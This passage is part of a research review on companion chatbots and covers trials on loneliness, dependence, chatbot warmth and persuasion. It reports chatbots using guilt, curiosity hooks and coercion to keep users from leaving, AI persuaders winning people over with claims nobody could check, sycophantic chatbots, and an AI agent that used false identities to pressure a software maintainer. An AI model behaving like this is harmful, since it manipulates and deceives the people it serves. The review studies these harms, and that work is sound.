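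Even these comparisons do not rest purely on random assignment, because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for the minutes each person spent with ChatGPT, which the voice itself affected. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and people with text averaged 4.4. The adjusted result therefore compares voice and text users who talked for equally long, and leaves out any effect the voice had by making people talk longer. If each extra minute caused a 0.10-point rise in dependence, which is one reading of the trial's figures on heavy use, the additional 1.8 minutes would add 0.18 points and more than cancel the voice's apparent advantage of 0.11.

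The trial is best known for these figures on heavy use. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day finished the four weeks lonelier (0.03) and socialised less (-0.05). They also scored higher on dependence (0.10) and problematic use (0.04). Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's starting scores, which rules out the explanation that heavy users had simply been lonelier all along. But a change during the month could still explain the result. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might feel lonelier, see fewer friends and talk to ChatGPT for longer because of the breakup. The range of use was also narrow. The average was 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged 28, whereas some Replika users talked for hours.

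Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. On average, participants became very slightly less lonely over the month and socialised very slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The trial counts against one simple form of the ethics warnings, that a more human-like chatbot always draws people in more deeply. Conversations were more emotional in text than with either voice, and users disclosed more about themselves. This may be because typing is more private than speaking, and people reading a reply can imagine whatever voice they like. The link between time and dependence was also stronger for people given impersonal topics than for people who chose their own. That would fit claim 17, that people come to rely on a chatbot through practical help, but the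 evidence has the same limitation as before, because the trial did not assign how long people used the chatbot.

### Trials that found relief, and trials that found nothing

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) compared talking to a companion chatbot with other activities. Participants rated their loneliness before and after a session. Their loneliness fell about as much after talking to the chatbot as after talking to another person, and more than after watching YouTube videos. Participants had expected less benefit from the chatbot than they got. In a second experiment, participants talked to the companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, and felt less lonely after their conversations throughout that week.

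Participants who rate their loneliness both before and after chatting with a companion chatbot can guess what the researchers hope to find. De Freitas and colleagues therefore ran a further experiment that asked about loneliness only afterwards, and the benefit remained. They also compared an empathetic companion with a plain assistant and a very limited chatbot. The relief seemed to come mainly from feeling heard, and less from how competently the chatbot handled the conversation. Weizenbaum noticed the same feeling in ELIZA's users in 1966 and at first called it useful, though he later called it dangerous. If De Freitas and colleagues are right, the comfort comes largely from the feeling that the ethics critics warned about.

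*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found no such benefit. It assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle, and 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (a questionnaire about belonging and satisfaction with one's social life) or the effect they thought the activity had on their relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but the difference had disappeared by the end.

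This trial is unusual because it also measured mind attribution. People who wanted company more at the start attributed more of a mind to Replika, and people who attributed more of a mind to it reported larger, mostly good effects on their relationships with family and friends. On the social health questionnaire, however, they had changed no more than anyone else. The trial therefore doesn't support the claim that seeing a mind in a chatbot harms people, at least over three weeks. But researchers can't randomly assign mind attribution, and the measure produced some odd results. Participants also attributed some mental states to the word games, perhaps because they felt they were playing against an opponent.

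Four weeks after the trial ended, the researchers asked participants whether they had continued. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. This result counts against the claim that companion apps are addictive to people in general, but less strongly against the claim that they are strongly habit-forming for a few.

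The largest trial varied the chatbot's character instead of comparing chatbot use with another activity. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted Llama, an openly available language model. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and researchers can find a direction in those numbers that corresponds to a trait. Adding some of that direction strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Kirk and colleagues used this method to make five versions of Llama, from a cold one that avoided any relationship to a very warm one that joked, described feelings and talked about itself. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version for short conversations every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again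 a month later.

At the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the gap was only about 4 points, because the warm versions had become less engaging and the cold ones more so. Participants with a warm version said they would be sadder to stop than those with a cold one (by 6 points) and felt better understood (by 10). Their sadness at stopping grew over the month even as they found the chatbot less engaging, mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose access, while their sense of being understood declined. The abstract reports no discernible benefit to psychological or social health after four weeks.

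Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" something while "liking" it less, a pattern that psychologists also study in addiction. The comparison is suggestive, but the effects are modest, and someone can be sad that a pleasant daily routine is ending without anything like an addiction. Average scores for sadness, reliance and feeling understood were all below the middle of the scale. The typical participant was not strongly attached after one month, which is relevant to claim 16, that about half of people would bond with a tailored companion after some months.

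The finding that warmth's appeal faded over time matters more for the safety warnings. A company that asks users to rate a few replies will learn that they like warmth, but will overestimate how much they will like it a month later. Claims 10, 11 and 15 all depend on such a gap between what training rewards and what serves the user. This trial measured the gap directly, although the researchers set the model's warmth themselves and did not train it on ratings.

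### Why the results differ

The positive and null results can be reconciled because the studies measured different things. De Freitas and colleagues measured how lonely people felt just before and just after a chat. Guingrich and Graziano used a questionnaire with statements such as "I am no longer close to anyone", and one pleasant conversation is unlikely to change how someone responds to that. A chatbot could make someone feel a little less lonely every evening without changing how many friends they have at the end of the month.

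The comparison group also matters. If Replika and Wordle relieve boredom equally well, a trial that compares them will show no effect, while a trial that compares Replika with doing nothing will show one. Kirk and colleagues compared warm models with cold ones, so their comparison would not reveal a benefit that both provided. The length of a trial probably matters too. The appeal of the warm models faded over twenty sessions, so a benefit measured in the first week may not last into the second month.

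Most participants were not the people critics worry about. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, 71.5 per cent had never used a companion chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano recruited from a general panel of survey-takers and, for security, asked them not to tell Replika anything sensitive, although confiding is what many Replika users value most. Their trial was also small, with about 78 people in each group. It could reliably detect only differences of nearly half a standard deviation or more, and would probably have missed a real benefit or harm half that size.

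Personal conversations slightly lowered dependence in the MIT and OpenAI trial, but in Kirk and colleagues' trial emotional topics raised reliance by nearly 9 points compared with political ones. The measures may explain this remaining disagreement. Kirk and colleagues' measure of reliance included wanting to discuss one's problems with the AI and acting on its advice. People who have spent a month discussing their problems with the AI will naturally score higher on that measure than people who have argued with it about policy.

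### Goodbyes in six companion apps

None of these trials tested whether companies' products put pressure on users. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) looked for such pressure when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play a user, exchange four messages with a chatbot and then say it was leaving. They did this 200 times with each of six apps, and two people judged whether each reply tried to stop the user from leaving.

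PolyBuzz produced such replies in 59 per cent of cases, Talkie in 57, Replika in 31, Character.ai in 26.5 and Chai in 13.5. Flourish, a mental well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. The average usually quoted, 37.4 per cent, excludes Flourish. Including it lowers the average to about 31 per cent (374 / 1,200).

About a third of the 374 replies suggested the user was leaving too soon. A fifth implied the chatbot would suffer if left alone, and another fifth pressed the user to answer a question. Others hinted at something the user would miss, continued the conversation as if the user had not said goodbye, or described holding the user back by force.

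Real users say goodbye less often than GPT-4o did. The same researchers found a farewell in 23.2 per cent of conversations on Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in 11.5 per cent on Flourish. If users of the other five apps say goodbye at similar rates, 4 to 9 per cent of their conversations would contain this kind of pressure. But people said goodbye more often in longer conversations, so the heaviest users would encounter it most.

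The subject of this research is usually called manipulation by design, but the audit provides evidence of manipulation without establishing that it was designed. As with Sydney's declarations of love, the source of the pressure cannot be determined from the reply alone. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a possessive vampire who grabs the user by the arm may be behaving as another user wrote him. De Freitas and colleagues list the origin of the replies as an open question. Flourish shows that a companion app can work without manipulative replies, but it differs from the others in its purpose, business model and presumably much else, so nobody can say which difference was responsible.

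### What the pressure achieves

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 adults talk to a companion chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got one of six replies at random and could then leave at once or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 other people read one of the replies in an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

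| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids leaving | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that it never got an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
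| Says that it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five replies kept people chatting longer than the neutral one. The abstract's figure for the increase in engagement, "up to 14×", is correct for messages but sounds more dramatic than the effect was. People who got a friendly goodbye hardly ever wrote again, so even the strongest reply led to only between three and four extra messages and less than a minute and a half more in the chat. In a sample of people who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they were leaving. Many were just being polite, including one person who had already said goodbye and reassured Jessie that it had been "more than enough".

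The most effective reply, "Before you go, I want to say one more thing," was also the mildest. It made people curious, and it is debatable whether that counts as emotional manipulation. The pleading reply fits the definition much better, but it kept people in the chat only 26 seconds longer than the neutral goodbye. Guilt did not explain any of the effects, but anger did, because people annoyed by some of the replies stayed to tell the chatbot off.

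However, guilt may work only in a longer relationship. Replika users who wrote about feeling guilty had known their companion for months, while these participants had met Jessie 15 minutes earlier. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen, which suggests that arousing curiosity doesn't require a bond. De Freitas and colleagues did not test the pleading reply in this way, and nobody has tested any of the replies on people who have had the same companion for a year.

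As the last column of the table shows, the coercive and pleading replies made readers much more inclined to quit, to warn others and to think the company deserved a lawsuit. The hint did not measurably increase any of these. A company that tracked only time spent and cancellations would therefore drop the replies that users resent and keep the hint, which prolongs conversations without bothering them. Readers were stating their intentions after seeing two lines about an invented app, so their answers are a poor guide to what attached customers would do. But the pattern makes claim 8, on chatbots tuned like recommender systems, more plausible, because it shows that there is an easily measured reward for longer conversations and that a chatbot can earn it with a single sentence.

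The experiment also adds evidence for claim 10 that the Bing transcripts lacked, by showing that emotional messages can change what users do in a way that would benefit a system rewarded for engagement. Evidence about training is still missing, because the researchers scripted Jessie's replies and no outsider knows whether any of the six companies rewards its model for keeping people in a conversation.

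### Persuasion in a quarter of an hour

Barnes expected chatbots to influence people through months of company rather than one clever conversation, and the evidence at the time supported her. A 2023 review found that AI systems were, on average, no more persuasive than people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first published in June 2026, tests her expectation using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Several of its authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

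Each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an unidentified partner for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The partner was either a leading language model or a person motivated to persuade. The human partners included ordinary members of an online panel, people who had come through a four-round persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters and 19 professional canvassers. The debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 similar conversations in their careers.

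Compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics, the ordinary people moved opinion by 4.7 points, the canvassers by 6.9, the tournament's best by 7.2, the debaters by 8.3 and the AI models by about 13. Forty-three debaters came back for coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They then moved opinion by 9.7 points, still less than the AI models.

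The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. It produced 294 words per message almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted very closely how far opinions moved. Whether the claims were true made little difference, and participants were almost entirely unable to tell when their partner was making things up.

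This is a different danger from the one in most of the warnings. The AI could influence people without flattery, guilt or a bond with the user, by giving many more reasons than anyone could check. That does not count as emotional manipulation, even where the reasons were false. The finding also gives little support to claim 16, which concerns the pull of a familiar companion, because these partners were strangers.

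In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7. It is easy to give away a pound you have just received, but the result at least shows an effect on people's behaviour, not just on their survey answers.

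The immediate results fit the older expectation poorly. Fifteen minutes was enough to move people a long way on a policy, and 48 per cent of those who initially opposed it ended up in favour after talking to an AI. However, the debaters had picked topics they thought they could win, and few people have deep convictions about a policy they are reading about in a paid survey. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had vanished. The effect on donations was no longer detectable either. Lasting influence may therefore still depend on how often people come back, as Barnes thought, but no one has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

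The experiments also do not show that anyone's chatbot is persuading them now. The researchers instructed the models to argue one side, whereas the sycophantic chatbots in the court cases agreed with what users already believed. The experiments also used text, which suited the AI best. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared answers or type while they waited, and they might do better face to face.

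The models in these experiments argued for whatever the researchers told them to, but the safety researchers also feared systems that would pressure people in order to achieve a goal. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) had used false identities to pressure a software maintainer. This is closer to what the safety researchers feared than anything a companion app does at the end of a chat, although one report cannot show how common such behaviour is.

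### Who is missing from the trials

The harms in the court files are too rare for trials of this size to measure. If a month of daily use caused a serious crisis in one person in 1,000, a trial with 981 participants would have a 37 per cent chance of including no cases. If one case occurred, nobody could tell whether the chatbot caused it. A trial with no cases would still be compatible with a true rate of about three in 1,000, which would be 2.4 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

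The participants in these trials were also all adults, so the results provide no direct evidence about teenage users like Sewell Setzer or Adam Raine. De Freitas and colleagues name adolescents as a priority for future work because adolescents make up a large share of companion app users. However, an experiment that assigned 14-year-olds to a chatbot that sends messages begging them not to leave would be hard to justify.

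The same applies to people who are already ill. An ethics committee is unlikely to let researchers give a manic patient a chatbot that agrees with everything, and Kirk and colleagues monitored their participants' welfare throughout. These precautions protect the people most likely to be harmed, but they also mean that a reassuring average is weak evidence about those people. For them, case reports and chat logs will probably remain the main evidence, although it is hard to establish cause from either.

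The longest of these trials lasted four weeks, at five or ten minutes a day, and the researchers paid people or reminded them to keep going. Someone who has chosen to confide in the same companion every night for three years has had perhaps a hundred times as much contact with it. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship predicts lower well-being through less interaction with other people, which is what Turkle feared (claim 4). Four-week trials cannot test that, because friendships usually take longer than a month to lapse.
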